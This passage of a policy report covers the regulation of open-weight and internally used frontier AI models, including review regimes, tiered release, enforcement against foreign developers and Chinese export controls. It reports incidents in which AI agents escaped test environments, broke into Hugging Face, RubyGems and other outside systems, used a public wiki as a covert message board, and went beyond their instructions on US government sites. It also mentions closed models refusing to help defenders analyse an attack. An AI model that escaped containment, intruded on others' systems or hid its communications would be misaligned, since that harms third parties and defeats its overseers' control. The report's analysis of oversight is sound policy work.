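However, the developer of a closed model monitors its use and can block users, tighten the safeguards or switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Bengio and colleagues report that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. They also warn that small additions to risk can accumulate over many releases, even if each looks acceptable alone. On balance, the exemption puts the review in the wrong place, because it limits the review to models that officials could still withdraw after a mistake.

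MacCarthy goes further and wants the government to ban open-weight models that fail the review. He accepts that some people would still get them, but compares the ban to gun control and laws against child sexual abuse material, which help even though criminals break them. Most users get weights from a repository or run them on a large American cloud service, and US law applies to both. The five withdrawals support his case for ordinary users and companies, but less so for the few people determined to get the weights. He also concedes that dealing with offshore services would require international cooperation, particularly with China.

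An open-weight model also needs a different kind of review from a closed one. Reviewers should judge what the model could do without its safeguards, since they can't count on the safeguards to survive. They also need to settle any fixes before release. For example, nobody can remove hazardous material from the training data of copies that are already out. According to Bengio and colleagues, removing it before training can be ten times as effective against later tampering as defences that developers add afterwards, although it may also weaken useful abilities.

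Even a careful review may miss something. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian MPs that current tests can prove that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang suggests that testers first write down which attackers they are considering, including their skills, money and time. A model that gives little help to a lone amateur may still be of real help to a funded laboratory, and both will have the model after an open release.

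### The case for openness

While officials debated restrictions on Chinese models, the technology industry organised in favour of open weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, began with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face. By 2 August it had 235, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Amazon signed after the first version came out, but Anthropic did not sign.

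The economic argument for open weights is that an organisation can build on an advanced model without paying to train one, use a cheap specialised model where a frontier model would be wasteful, and keep confidential data on its own machines. Competition between many suppliers lowers prices and prevents a few companies from controlling the technology. Bengio and colleagues add that local developers can adapt open models to languages and tasks that large companies neglect.

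The stakes are higher for poorer countries. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI models use. Most governments cannot train a frontier model, so without open weights they have to rent one from a foreign company and send their data abroad. Gomes also argues that restrictions push people towards smuggled chips, offshore providers and secret use, where regulators see less.

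Customers also value open weights for the independence they give. In the Fable 5 episode, one letter from Washington cut off customers worldwide, and CEPS notes that Europe had no say in it. Anyone running an open-weight model on their own hardware would have kept working. The same independence is a problem for regulators, because a government cannot take the weights away even when it has good reasons to.

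The signatories also argue that openness helps safety, because outside researchers can examine open models, find flaws and develop safeguards, whereas closed models may fail in ways that only their developers can see. They add that defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. In an example from that month, OpenAI models undergoing a hacking test escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, leading American closed models refused to process the data because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers, so the company used an open Chinese model instead.

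Predictions of disaster have so far not come true. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) favoured limits on some releases but acknowledged that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended monitoring.

Many of the signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia sells the chips that run the models. Anthropic, meanwhile, sells access to closed ones. The arguments have to be judged on their merits, and they are sound for the great majority of models. A model that can summarise contracts but cannot help anyone attack a power grid should be open if its developer wants it to be.

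The dispute is about a small number of very capable models. The letter concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that altered versions are difficult to trace, but argues that openness helps defenders more. Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied on 27 July that he did not believe this was reliably true. In the statement, which Anthropic published, he denied that the company had ever sought a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

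Zhang explains that defenders may be at a disadvantage in cybersecurity because an attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to deal with all of them. Hugging Face's experience shows that open models can help a well-staffed technology company during an attack, but we can't infer from it how a small hospital would fare if every criminal group had the same model.

### Releasing in tiers

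Several proposals try to keep most of the benefits of openness while holding back the most dangerous models. Özcan and colleagues would require developers to show that a model is safe enough before publishing its weights, with stricter conditions for more capable models. They object that one company can currently freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

Toh and Jain set out three tiers. Models for learning would have deliberately limited abilities, and anyone could download them. Models for research and business might require users to register, with closer checks for more capable models. Frontier models would be available only to vetted organisations through services that record their use, and nobody could download the weights.

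A regulator would rate each model on its capability, its autonomy, its area of use, and its declared purpose and safety record. The highest of these ratings would decide the tier, so a developer could not move a powerful model into the lowest tier by calling it educational. The scheme's weak point is that somebody has to set the boundaries between tiers and persuade other countries to accept them. If one country puts a model in the top tier but another allows it on a public website, the model is in practice available in both.

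Dries Buytaert, the founder of the Drupal software project, starts from the opposite presumption in *Responsibility follows control*, that publication should be allowed by default. He would regulate those who build and use products with the model. He would let a government block a release only with clear evidence that publication would make mass-casualty or similar harm much easier, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had crossed that threshold, though he expected one to do so eventually.

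The second half of his test is the substitution problem again. A block is most useful when the model would be the first of its kind with public weights, because the delay protects everyone until somebody else publishes an equivalent.

A developer can also release a model in stages. It might first give access to outside testers, then sell hosted access for some months, and publish the weights only if no serious problems appear. Every stage except the last is reversible. This would suit officials who doubt their own tests, because real use reveals problems that a 30-day review misses.

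### How long the interval lasts

In June 2026 CEPS estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six months. ComplexDiscovery reports that after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in late July, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scored the model at 57 on its index, about three points behind the strongest closed model. That gap is small, though points don't convert neatly into months.

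Older estimates were higher. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported a lag of less than one year. The methods differ, so the figures don't form a precise trend, but an official who still plans for a one-year delay is probably overestimating it.

Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. If the six-month lag stayed the same, open-weight models would match its hacking ability around 9 December. The 18-day shutdown in June changed that date only if it slowed down the developers of rival models.

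Other dangerous abilities may spread sooner. Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model's practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Zhang reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Theft could end the interval at once by putting the frontier model itself into circulation. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025 but doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

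### Using the interval to prepare

When a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, officials should assume that people will be able to download a similar model within months, and should start preparing that day. In cybersecurity, this mainly means using the new model to find flaws in important software and fixing them before attackers have an equivalent model.

The June executive order provides for some of this. It creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury with the NSA and other agencies, to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and distribute patches in order of priority. It also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

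The time available to update systems is the lag plus any early access, minus the time it takes to find flaws and write patches. For example, a utility that has 400 vulnerable systems and can update 20 a week needs 20 weeks. If the lag is six months (26 weeks), early access adds four weeks, and finding the flaws and writing the patches takes six, the utility has 24 weeks, which is enough. With a three-month lag, it has only 11 weeks. It would update 220 systems and leave 180 exposed, unless it raised its pace to about 37 a week.

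If it can't work that fast, it should start with the systems whose failure would do the most harm and disconnect or isolate those that must wait. Delay is particularly dangerous once a patch is public, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes. Offline backups, which Bengio and colleagues give as an example of a recovery measure, let an organisation restore its systems without paying a ransom.

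Early access mostly helps the organisations that get it. Anthropic first shared Mythos with a select group that included Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, large technology companies that are among the organisations best able to protect themselves. CEPS reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, spent weeks asking to join. CEPS wants the EU's AI Office to be able to test models' hacking abilities itself, so that it doesn't depend on developers' reports.

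Preparing for biological misuse takes longer. Bengio and colleagues list measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting outbreaks early and stockpiling vaccines and medical equipment, but they caution that there is little evidence of how well most of them work against AI-related threats. A government can't put these measures in place in a few months, so it has to begin before any model reaches the danger level.

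Defenders can use open weights too. ComplexDiscovery reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, security teams concluded they should keep a capable model on their own machines in case a hosted one refuses to help during an emergency. They need to install and practise with it beforehand, and make sure it will still run if the rest of their network is down.

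## Enforcing against a developer in another country

When Moonshot published Kimi K3, laws in many countries applied to the model, but only the Chinese government could have made the company hold it back. Under international law, a state has broad power to make rules about conduct abroad, but it needs the other state's consent to enforce them there. The EU can fine a company in Beijing, but it can't send inspectors to the company's offices or take money from its Chinese bank account. Its influence over the company comes mainly from what the company has, or wants, in the EU.

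### From a claim of jurisdiction to the loss of a market

A regulator first establishes jurisdiction by connecting the developer to its territory. Officials can usually gather the evidence remotely, such as prices in the local currency, a contract with a local customer, or a successful sign-up from a local address. They should save it before they contact the developer, who could quickly change the website. Some developers dispute jurisdiction from the start. When Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the companies behind the chatbot replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them.

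The regulator then has to serve the developer, which means delivering formal notice in a way that a court will accept. This takes a day if the developer has a local office or representative. If it has neither, the regulator may have to ask the foreign government to deliver the papers. The main treaty on service, the Hague Service Convention, covers only civil and commercial matters, so it may not help with a regulatory fine. China also objects to service by post. An email may prove that the company knew about the case, but a court may still not accept it as service.

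A regulator can get a developer's documents only if the developer has staff or servers in the regulator's jurisdiction or is willing to cooperate. The developer's home country may forbid cooperation. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law prohibits anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement body without the Chinese authorities' approval. Officials can still test an open-weight model on their own machines, or buy access to a hosted one, but they can't get the training data or the developer's internal incident reports by testing. They should therefore build a case they can prove with tests and public evidence alone.

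Imposing a fine is the easiest step, because the regulator can do it in the developer's absence. Collecting it is much harder. The EU treaties make the European Commission's fines enforceable through national courts, so bailiffs anywhere in the Union can seize a developer's bank accounts or the money that European customers owe it. Elsewhere the Commission needs a foreign court's help, and courts rarely enforce another country's penalties. In the United States, the model statute on foreign money judgments that most states have adopted expressly excludes fines.

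If the developer still refuses to comply, the regulator can prohibit it from doing business in the territory. A developer that ignores the fine may ignore the prohibition too, and the regulator then needs local intermediaries such as app stores, network operators, payment firms and cloud hosts to enforce it. The threat of losing the market may be enough to secure compliance, but only if the developer earns a lot there.

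Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €200 million, makes a profit of €1.5 million a year in the EU, and has €2 million there in bank accounts and unpaid invoices. Its maximum fine under the AI Act is €15 million, or ten years of its European profit, but the Commission could seize €2 million at most. The developer would do better to leave than to pay in full. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion and a yearly EU profit of €2 billion would face a maximum fine of €1.2 billion, or about seven months of that profit, and would probably pay in order to stay. Officials can make this estimate before they open a case.

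### The AI Act's reach

A foreign developer comes under the EU's AI Act if it places a model on the EU market. This includes supplying the model for free in the course of a commercial activity. The Commission's 2025 guidelines give uploading a model to a public repository as one example of placing it on the market.

A developer can stay outside the EU's rules by clearly excluding the EU from its market. Meta did this with its Llama 4 models, whose licence withholds rights from people and companies based there. If a European company builds such a model into a product anyway, the guidelines treat that company as the provider. This gives the regulator a company in Europe to deal with, though not the one that trained the model.

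The Act reaches further for AI systems than for models, because it also covers foreign providers whose systems produce output that someone uses in the EU. Slaughter and May point out that one piece of content generated in India and shared on social media in Europe could bring the original provider under the Act. The Commission has since said that incidental or unforeseeable use should not be enough on its own. Even so, the rule covers far more companies than any authority could pursue.

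Article 54 deals with the problem of service by requiring non-EU providers to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they place a general-purpose model on the market. The AI Office can address the representative instead of the provider. The representative checks that the provider has prepared its technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and gives it to the AI Office on request. A representative who believes that the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why.

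If a developer appoints a representative, officials have an address and a set of documents within reach. A developer that never appoints one has broken the Act, but the Commission then has to collect the fine from the same absent company. If a representative resigns, the Commission gets a useful warning that something is wrong but loses its only contact in Europe.

Many open-weight developers don't need a representative. The Act exempts a provider that releases its model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and that publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The MIT licence of GLM-5.2 qualifies, but a licence that bars commercial use does not. An exempt provider is also exempt from most of the documentation duties, though it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

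The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the Commission can also designate models on other grounds. Slaughter and May identify a gap in the presumption for models trained by distillation. Such a model can acquire many of a larger model's abilities with much less computing, and the Commission's guidelines do not count the computing that went into the larger model. A distilled open-weight model could therefore be nearly as capable as a frontier model and keep its exemption until the Commission designates it.

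Designation gives the Commission more authority over the developer but no authority over the model's weights. CEPS reports that authorities in 13 jurisdictions investigated DeepSeek after it became popular in January 2025. It concludes that a representative is of little use once people are sharing copies of the weights with each other.

### The AI Office's first requests

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent providers requests for information, an early test of how far these rules work. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. The requests showed that it now expected providers to have checked whether their models fell under the rules, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models or found another way to meet its requirements.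 Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. A provider that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer can be fined under Article 101.

The recipients' names are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether any Chinese developer received or answered a request. The first list of companies that had signed the code, which the Commission published in August 2025, was discouraging because it included no Chinese developer. An official who wants to know how far the AI Office's authority extends should ask it how many requests went to developers outside Europe and the United States, how many of those developers answered, and how many had a representative.

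The AI Office has few people to pursue developers that don't answer. The unit that evaluates frontier models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and the whole office had more than 125 in 2025, by the Commission's count. If the unit had to watch 12 developers, it would have three people for each, and a developer that doesn't answer takes more work than one that sends its documents. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could bring in evidence from inside a company that refuses to provide any.

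### The fines against Clearview AI

The longest-running test of fines against an AI company with no local presence comes from data protection law. Clearview AI, a New York company, has copied billions of photographs of faces from the web and sells police forces a tool for searching them. Between 2022 and 2024, five European authorities fined it and ordered it to delete their residents' data or stop processing it.

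| Authority | Date | Fine | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.55 million | Clearview appealed, and the case was still open in October 2025 |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | No proof of compliance, so a further €5.2 million in May 2023 |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | Clearview called the decision unenforceable |

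The fines from the four EU countries total €95.7 million, including the €5.2 million France added to its original €20 million fine, and Clearview is not known to have paid any of it. France had given the company two months to comply, after which it would owe €100,000 a day, so the added €5.2 million covers 52 days. If a company doesn't pay the original fine, a daily penalty only increases the amount it owes.

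Clearview's defence was that it had no office and no customers in the EU. In October 2023 a UK tribunal ruled that the Information Commissioner, the British data protection regulator, had no jurisdiction because Clearview served only foreign police and security agencies and their contractors, whose work lay outside the law's scope. In October 2025 a higher tribunal held that this exclusion protected foreign states' own activities but did not extend to a private company that sold services to them, and it sent the case back to the first tribunal. By then the regulator had spent more than three years establishing that its law applied, and it still had not collected any money or obtained proof of deletion.

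The Dutch authority then turned to Clearview's directors. It announced in 2024 that it would investigate whether it could hold them personally liable, on the ground that they knew of the violations, could have stopped them and chose not to. It is not known to have fined any of them. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. A conviction could bring prison sentences, though mainly for managers who travel to Europe. That would inconvenience executives with European customers or family, but an executive who never leaves the United States could ignore it.

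Some authorities decided the effort wasn't worthwhile. In 2021, Australia's privacy regulator ordered Clearview to delete the images it had collected from Australians, and Clearview dropped its appeal in 2023. A year later, the privacy commissioner announced she would take no further action against the company.

Plaintiffs in American courts won much more from Clearview. In 2022 it settled a case under Illinois's biometric privacy law by agreeing to stop selling access to its database to most private companies nationwide. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a second settlement, which gave the people in the photographs a 23% stake in the company, worth roughly $50 million. Clearview's assets and managers were in the same country as the courts. A foreign regulator that can't collect its own fine may therefore achieve more by giving its evidence to an authority or plaintiffs in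 the developer's home country, if the law there also prohibits the conduct.

Clearview was an especially hard target because it needed only photographs from Europe that anyone could see online. A developer that sells subscriptions to European businesses is far more exposed to enforcement. One that gives its weights away and earns its money at home is almost as hard to reach as Clearview, however capable its models are.

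### Governments that shield their companies

The developer's government may also oppose a foreign regulator's enforcement. In August 2026 China's justice ministry declared that the EU had exercised improper extraterritorial jurisdiction in its foreign-subsidies investigation of the Chinese retailer JD.com. According to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from a trade centre in Shenzhen, the ministry objected to how EU investigators had pursued Chinese entities across borders. It based the finding on Chinese regulations against such jurisdiction. Chinese companies that receive European demands for documents can cite this finding as a reason to refuse.

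European courts have not accepted that argument so far. In 2024 the Commission raided the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and demanded employees' emails stored on servers in China. Nuctech argued that complying could break Chinese law. The EU's General Court refused to suspend the demand, and Nuctech's appeal failed. But Nuctech had offices and sales in Europe, and a developer with neither could ignore such a ruling.

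Pressure on employees may increase. In July 2026 Chinese officials were considering making it an offence under the National Security Law to steal or leak Chinese companies' AI technology, according to a Reuters report summarised by the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). If the offence covered disclosure to foreign authorities, an engineer who answered a regulator's questions about training could face prosecution at home.

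The US government also defends its companies. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs against countries whose fines and digital rules he considered unfair to American firms. That December the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country over what it called censorship of Americans, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind much of the EU's technology law. A company may also seek protection in its home country's courts. The American message board 4chan sued the British media regulator, Ofcom, in a federal court in Washington in August 2025. When Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 two months later for failing to answer information requests, 4chan's lawyer said it would not pay.

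These threats can influence a case long before any court does. A regulator weighing a €15 million fine that it may never collect has to consider what tariffs would cost its country's exporters. A small state will often be sensible to drop the case, even if its law allows the fine.

### China's controls on its own developers

A developer's own government has none of these difficulties. It can visit the offices, question the engineers, freeze the accounts and stop the managers from travelling. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so how much control Beijing has over their developers matters to other countries.

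In Announcement No. 48, issued on 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and its science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and computing clusters. The ministries took comments until 15 November, and the additions will not be binding until the ministries publish a final catalogue.

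A second part of the announcement took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue is in force, anyone who wants to export a listed technology must first register with the commerce ministry, and exports already under way must be registered too. This covers selling the technology to a foreign buyer, licensing it for use abroad, letting it come under foreign control, and any other case where the ministry requires registration. The exporter must name the recipient, country, intended use and expected price. Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

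The draft controls would not apply to most models. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) summarises the thresholds posted by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. A large model would fall under the controls if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, if it has more than two trillion parameters (weights), or if it ranks among the ten most capable in the world. The training threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The controls would also cover models of any size trained on what Chinese law calls "important data", and would ban the export of models trained on the more sensitive "core data".

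Some AI abilities are on China's export control list by name. 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a news site's reprint of answers from the commerce ministry's spokesperson, lists AI-driven generation of malicious code as banned from export and AI-assisted discovery of software flaws as restricted. The spokesperson did not explain whether the restriction also covers a general-purpose model that is good at finding flaws. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work would also be banned from export.

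For everything in the restricted category, the treatment depends on how the model reaches people abroad. The table follows the spokesperson's answers.

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Online, through an API (a connection for other software), website or app | Outside the controls |
| As a light version that runs on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
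| As weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| As a new open-weight release | Licence, which the ministry grants automatically |
| On a cloud that the developer owns abroad | Licence, which the ministry can grant automatically |
| On other servers abroad | Licence |

Under the Chinese proposal, foreigners can use even the most capable model online, and the ministry steps in only when the technology leaves the country. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) concludes that ordinary users are unlikely to lose access. The US government, by contrast, restricted online access to Fable 5.

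This limits how much the Chinese controls can help another government. If French officials want a Chinese chatbot to stop serving users in France, the proposed rules give the Chinese government no new way to make it stop. The rules are more useful if the officials fear the release of a particular model's weights, because the Chinese government would know about the release in advance. But a ban on releasing the weights would leave foreigners with only the version on the developer's servers, so more of their data would go to China.

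### How much the registration proves

Yuyuan Tantian, a state-affiliated account, announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration and gained the right to publish models openly and license them overseas. Stan notes that neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment, so the claim depends on that one account.

If the post is true, both companies finished within six days, and registration is hardly slowing anyone down yet. The post also goes further than the official announcement, which requires companies to supply information before they export but does not describe any approval. A registered company may still prefer to wait for a sign that the ministry does not object, and the post suggests that both sides treat registration as permission.

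Opinions differ on what Beijing wants. Reuters reported in July, months before the October draft, that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). In August, Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the leadership had not decided. President Xi Jinping had just given a speech that called for openness but also demanded security and control, and Webster thinks observers who noticed only the call for openness misread it. After the draft, The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) suggested that Beijing was keeping the models flowing while making clear that it could stop them. According to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some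 AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), the commerce ministry calls the revision routine and denies that it targets any country.

The draft best fits the view in The Straits Times. A government that wanted to end open releases would be unlikely to license them automatically, but the ministry could make the licences discretionary without building a new system. The first real evidence of restriction will come if a prominent model is registered but not released. Foreign officials should track how long Chinese developers take to publish a model's weights after launching the hosted version, which was 11 days for Kimi K3. If that gap grows at several companies at once, Beijing is probably holding releases back.

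### What another state could gain by negotiation

Some of the spokesperson's reasons would be familiar to officials in Washington or Brussels. The ministry fears that criminals and other non-state groups could use AI-written malicious code against critical infrastructure, and it offers to cooperate on the spread of AI technology and the loss of control over it. In September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents, according to AsiaOne, but neither commits China to withholding a model.

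The most valuable request would be a delay before the first open release of a dangerous ability, which would give defenders longer to prepare. Advance notice would be a smaller but still useful request. Beijing could agree to warn other governments a month before a Chinese developer publishes a model above an agreed threshold, much as the American executive order invites US developers to give their own government up to 30 days. A request to recall published weights would achieve nothing, and the draft exempts them.

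China would want something in return, perhaps access to chips or the same restraint from American developers. The second request would be awkward for Washington, because its own review exempts open-weight models and it would be asking Beijing for a limit it doesn't impose at home.

An agreement with China alone would still leave developers in other countries free to publish. Suppose ten developers worldwide are close to releasing weights with a particular dangerous ability, and each has a 5% chance of doing so in any month. The chance that none of them does so within six months is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 5%. If eight of the ten are Chinese and Beijing holds them all back, only two could still release, and the chance rises to 0.95 to the power of 12, or 54%. If the governments of those two also held them back, it would rise to 100%.

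A promise not to publish a model's weights is unusually easy to verify because publication is public. Officials can watch the repositories and search for new models whose answers closely match those of the hosted version. They can also check that the model a developer publishes is the one both sides tested. The developer hands over the file's hash at the time of the test, and anyone can compare it with the hash of the published weights.

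Checking the model's abilities is harder. Foreign testers could use the online version, which the Chinese rules leave open to them, but its safeguards would hide much of what the model can do without them. The testers would need a version without safeguards, perhaps on a machine in China that both governments supervise. Even then, an agreement of this kind would not reveal private transfers or use by the Chinese state. It could protect against criminals with downloaded weights but would offer little assurance about either government's own conduct.

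The closest precedent has a mixed record. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. The security firm FireEye found that break-ins by the China-based groups it tracked fell from more than 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than 10 by May 2016. But the decline had begun a year before the agreement, and by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. The officials had to infer violations from stolen files and traces of malicious software, and China denied the accusations. A government that broke a promise to delay an open-weight release would find it harder to deny, since anyone could download the model, but by then the model would already be out.

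## Finding and halting a model used only inside its developer

Even if the United States and China agreed not to release dangerous weights, neither could see which models the other was using privately. Governments have much the same problem with companies at home. A developer in San Francisco has to obey American courts, but a model used only by its own staff has no download page, customers or price list to reveal that it exists. Officials have to learn about the model before they can look for a legal power to halt it, and after a halt they need a way to check that the developer has stopped using it.

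### How outsiders learn about internal models

Developers often use a model themselves long before they sell it, and some models are never sold. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*).

The version that staff use can also be riskier than the one customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which companies design to comply with any request, and internal agents that may be able to change the company's code or start training runs. Developers also use these models to build the next ones.

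In 2026 the public learned about internal models mainly when something went wrong. In July OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic said that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. In early September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Cornelißen reports that on 11 September outside researchers revealed that in May OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages.

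Two weeks later, OpenAI said it was reviewing incidents in which agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Condon (2026) adds in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the evaluation group Transluce found signs of a failed attempt to hack a Department of Education site. Transluce thought the agents came from OpenAI, but OpenAI had not confirmed this.

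A regulator relying on the news would have heard about the RubyGems incident four months late, and nothing about a model that caused no trouble outside the company.

### What developers have to disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most direct attempt to deal with internally used models. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must review those assessments before they release a model or use it "extensively" inside the company. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they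 propose.

The law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that lies in a summary can be fined. But loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer may not have to report an agent that breaks into another company's servers without injuring anyone.

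New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, its internal-use provisions are nearly identical to California's, but developers must also register with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and renew every two years. This gives officials a list of companies but not of the models they use. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

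The EU's rules could provide the earliest warning. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the systemic-risk threshold. Because developers plan their computing in advance, the Commission can be notified before training ends. But the detailed report on the model's abilities is due only when the provider places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper explain that for a purely internal model, the AI Office mainly gets a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

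| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must come forward? | Nobody has to register | Large developers, every two years | Providers of models above the threshold, within two weeks |
| Regular reports on internal use | Confidential summary every three months | Confidential summary every three months | None for a model that never reaches the market |
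| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Can officials test the model? | No | No | Yes, if the Act covers it |
| Can officials demand a halt? | No | No | Yes, if the Act covers it, with fines for refusal |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

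### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper compared these laws, as they stood in January 2026, with the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act and found three gaps that could leave an internal model without oversight.

One problem, called scope ambiguity, is that a law may leave it unclear whether internal use counts. California and New York don't define "extensively", so a company can decide for itself whether that means 50 engineers or 5,000. The problem is worse in the federal proposal. It would let officials request a model's code and weights, but the penalty for refusing is a ban on deployment, defined as release outside the company. A developer with no plans to release the model could ignore the ban. Companies also interpret their duties narrowly where they can. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the Californian and European rules, covers models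 the company has deployed externally and "in some cases" internally.

Another gap is that the rules are written for a fixed product. A company that sells a model has reasons to keep each version stable, but it can retrain an internal one every night and connect it to new tools every week. California requires a new disclosure when a model has changed substantially, but lets the company define what counts as substantial. The EU's code of practice relies on the provider to notice when its last safety assessment no longer holds. A developer could honestly judge each of 60 changes to be minor and still end up with a very different model.

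Quarterly summaries go out of date quickly too. The evaluation group METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the length of tasks models can complete, mostly in software, was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by about 78% between summaries.

The most serious gap is that officials know less about the model than the company does. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which officials need information to show that a law applies to a model, but can demand that information only after showing that the law applies. California and New York require companies to report, but officials there get summaries that they have no means of testing. By contrast, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at power plants, and drug companies submit trial protocols to regulators before they begin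 testing.

New York's register helps officials know whom to ask, but not what to ask about. The incidents of 2026 suggest that knowing what to ask about is harder, since OpenAI was already well known when its agents attacked RubyGems.

### Whether the AI Act covers internal use

The EU has the strongest powers of the three, but they may not apply to a model used only inside its developer. Pistillo, of the safety laboratory Apollo Research, argues that the AI Act covers most internal use but calls this an open question. Suppose, for example, that a developer in San Francisco trains a general-purpose model that it never sells. Its engineers, thirty of whom work in Dublin, connect the model to the company's code and chips, and use it to write software and run experiments for the next version of the company's public chatbot.

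Pistillo identifies four ways the Act could apply. It covers a provider that puts an AI system into service in the Union, which includes supplying it "for own use", so giving the Dublin engineers access would be enough. It also covers a provider that places a system on the market. Pistillo suggests that using a system in the company's own business might count as this, but doubts that this is the natural meaning of the words. Third, the Act covers organisations in the Union that use an AI system, such as the Dublin office. Finally, it covers companies elsewhere if people in the Union use their system's output. If the developer closed the Dublin accounts but kept sending Dublin code written by the model, it would still be covered.

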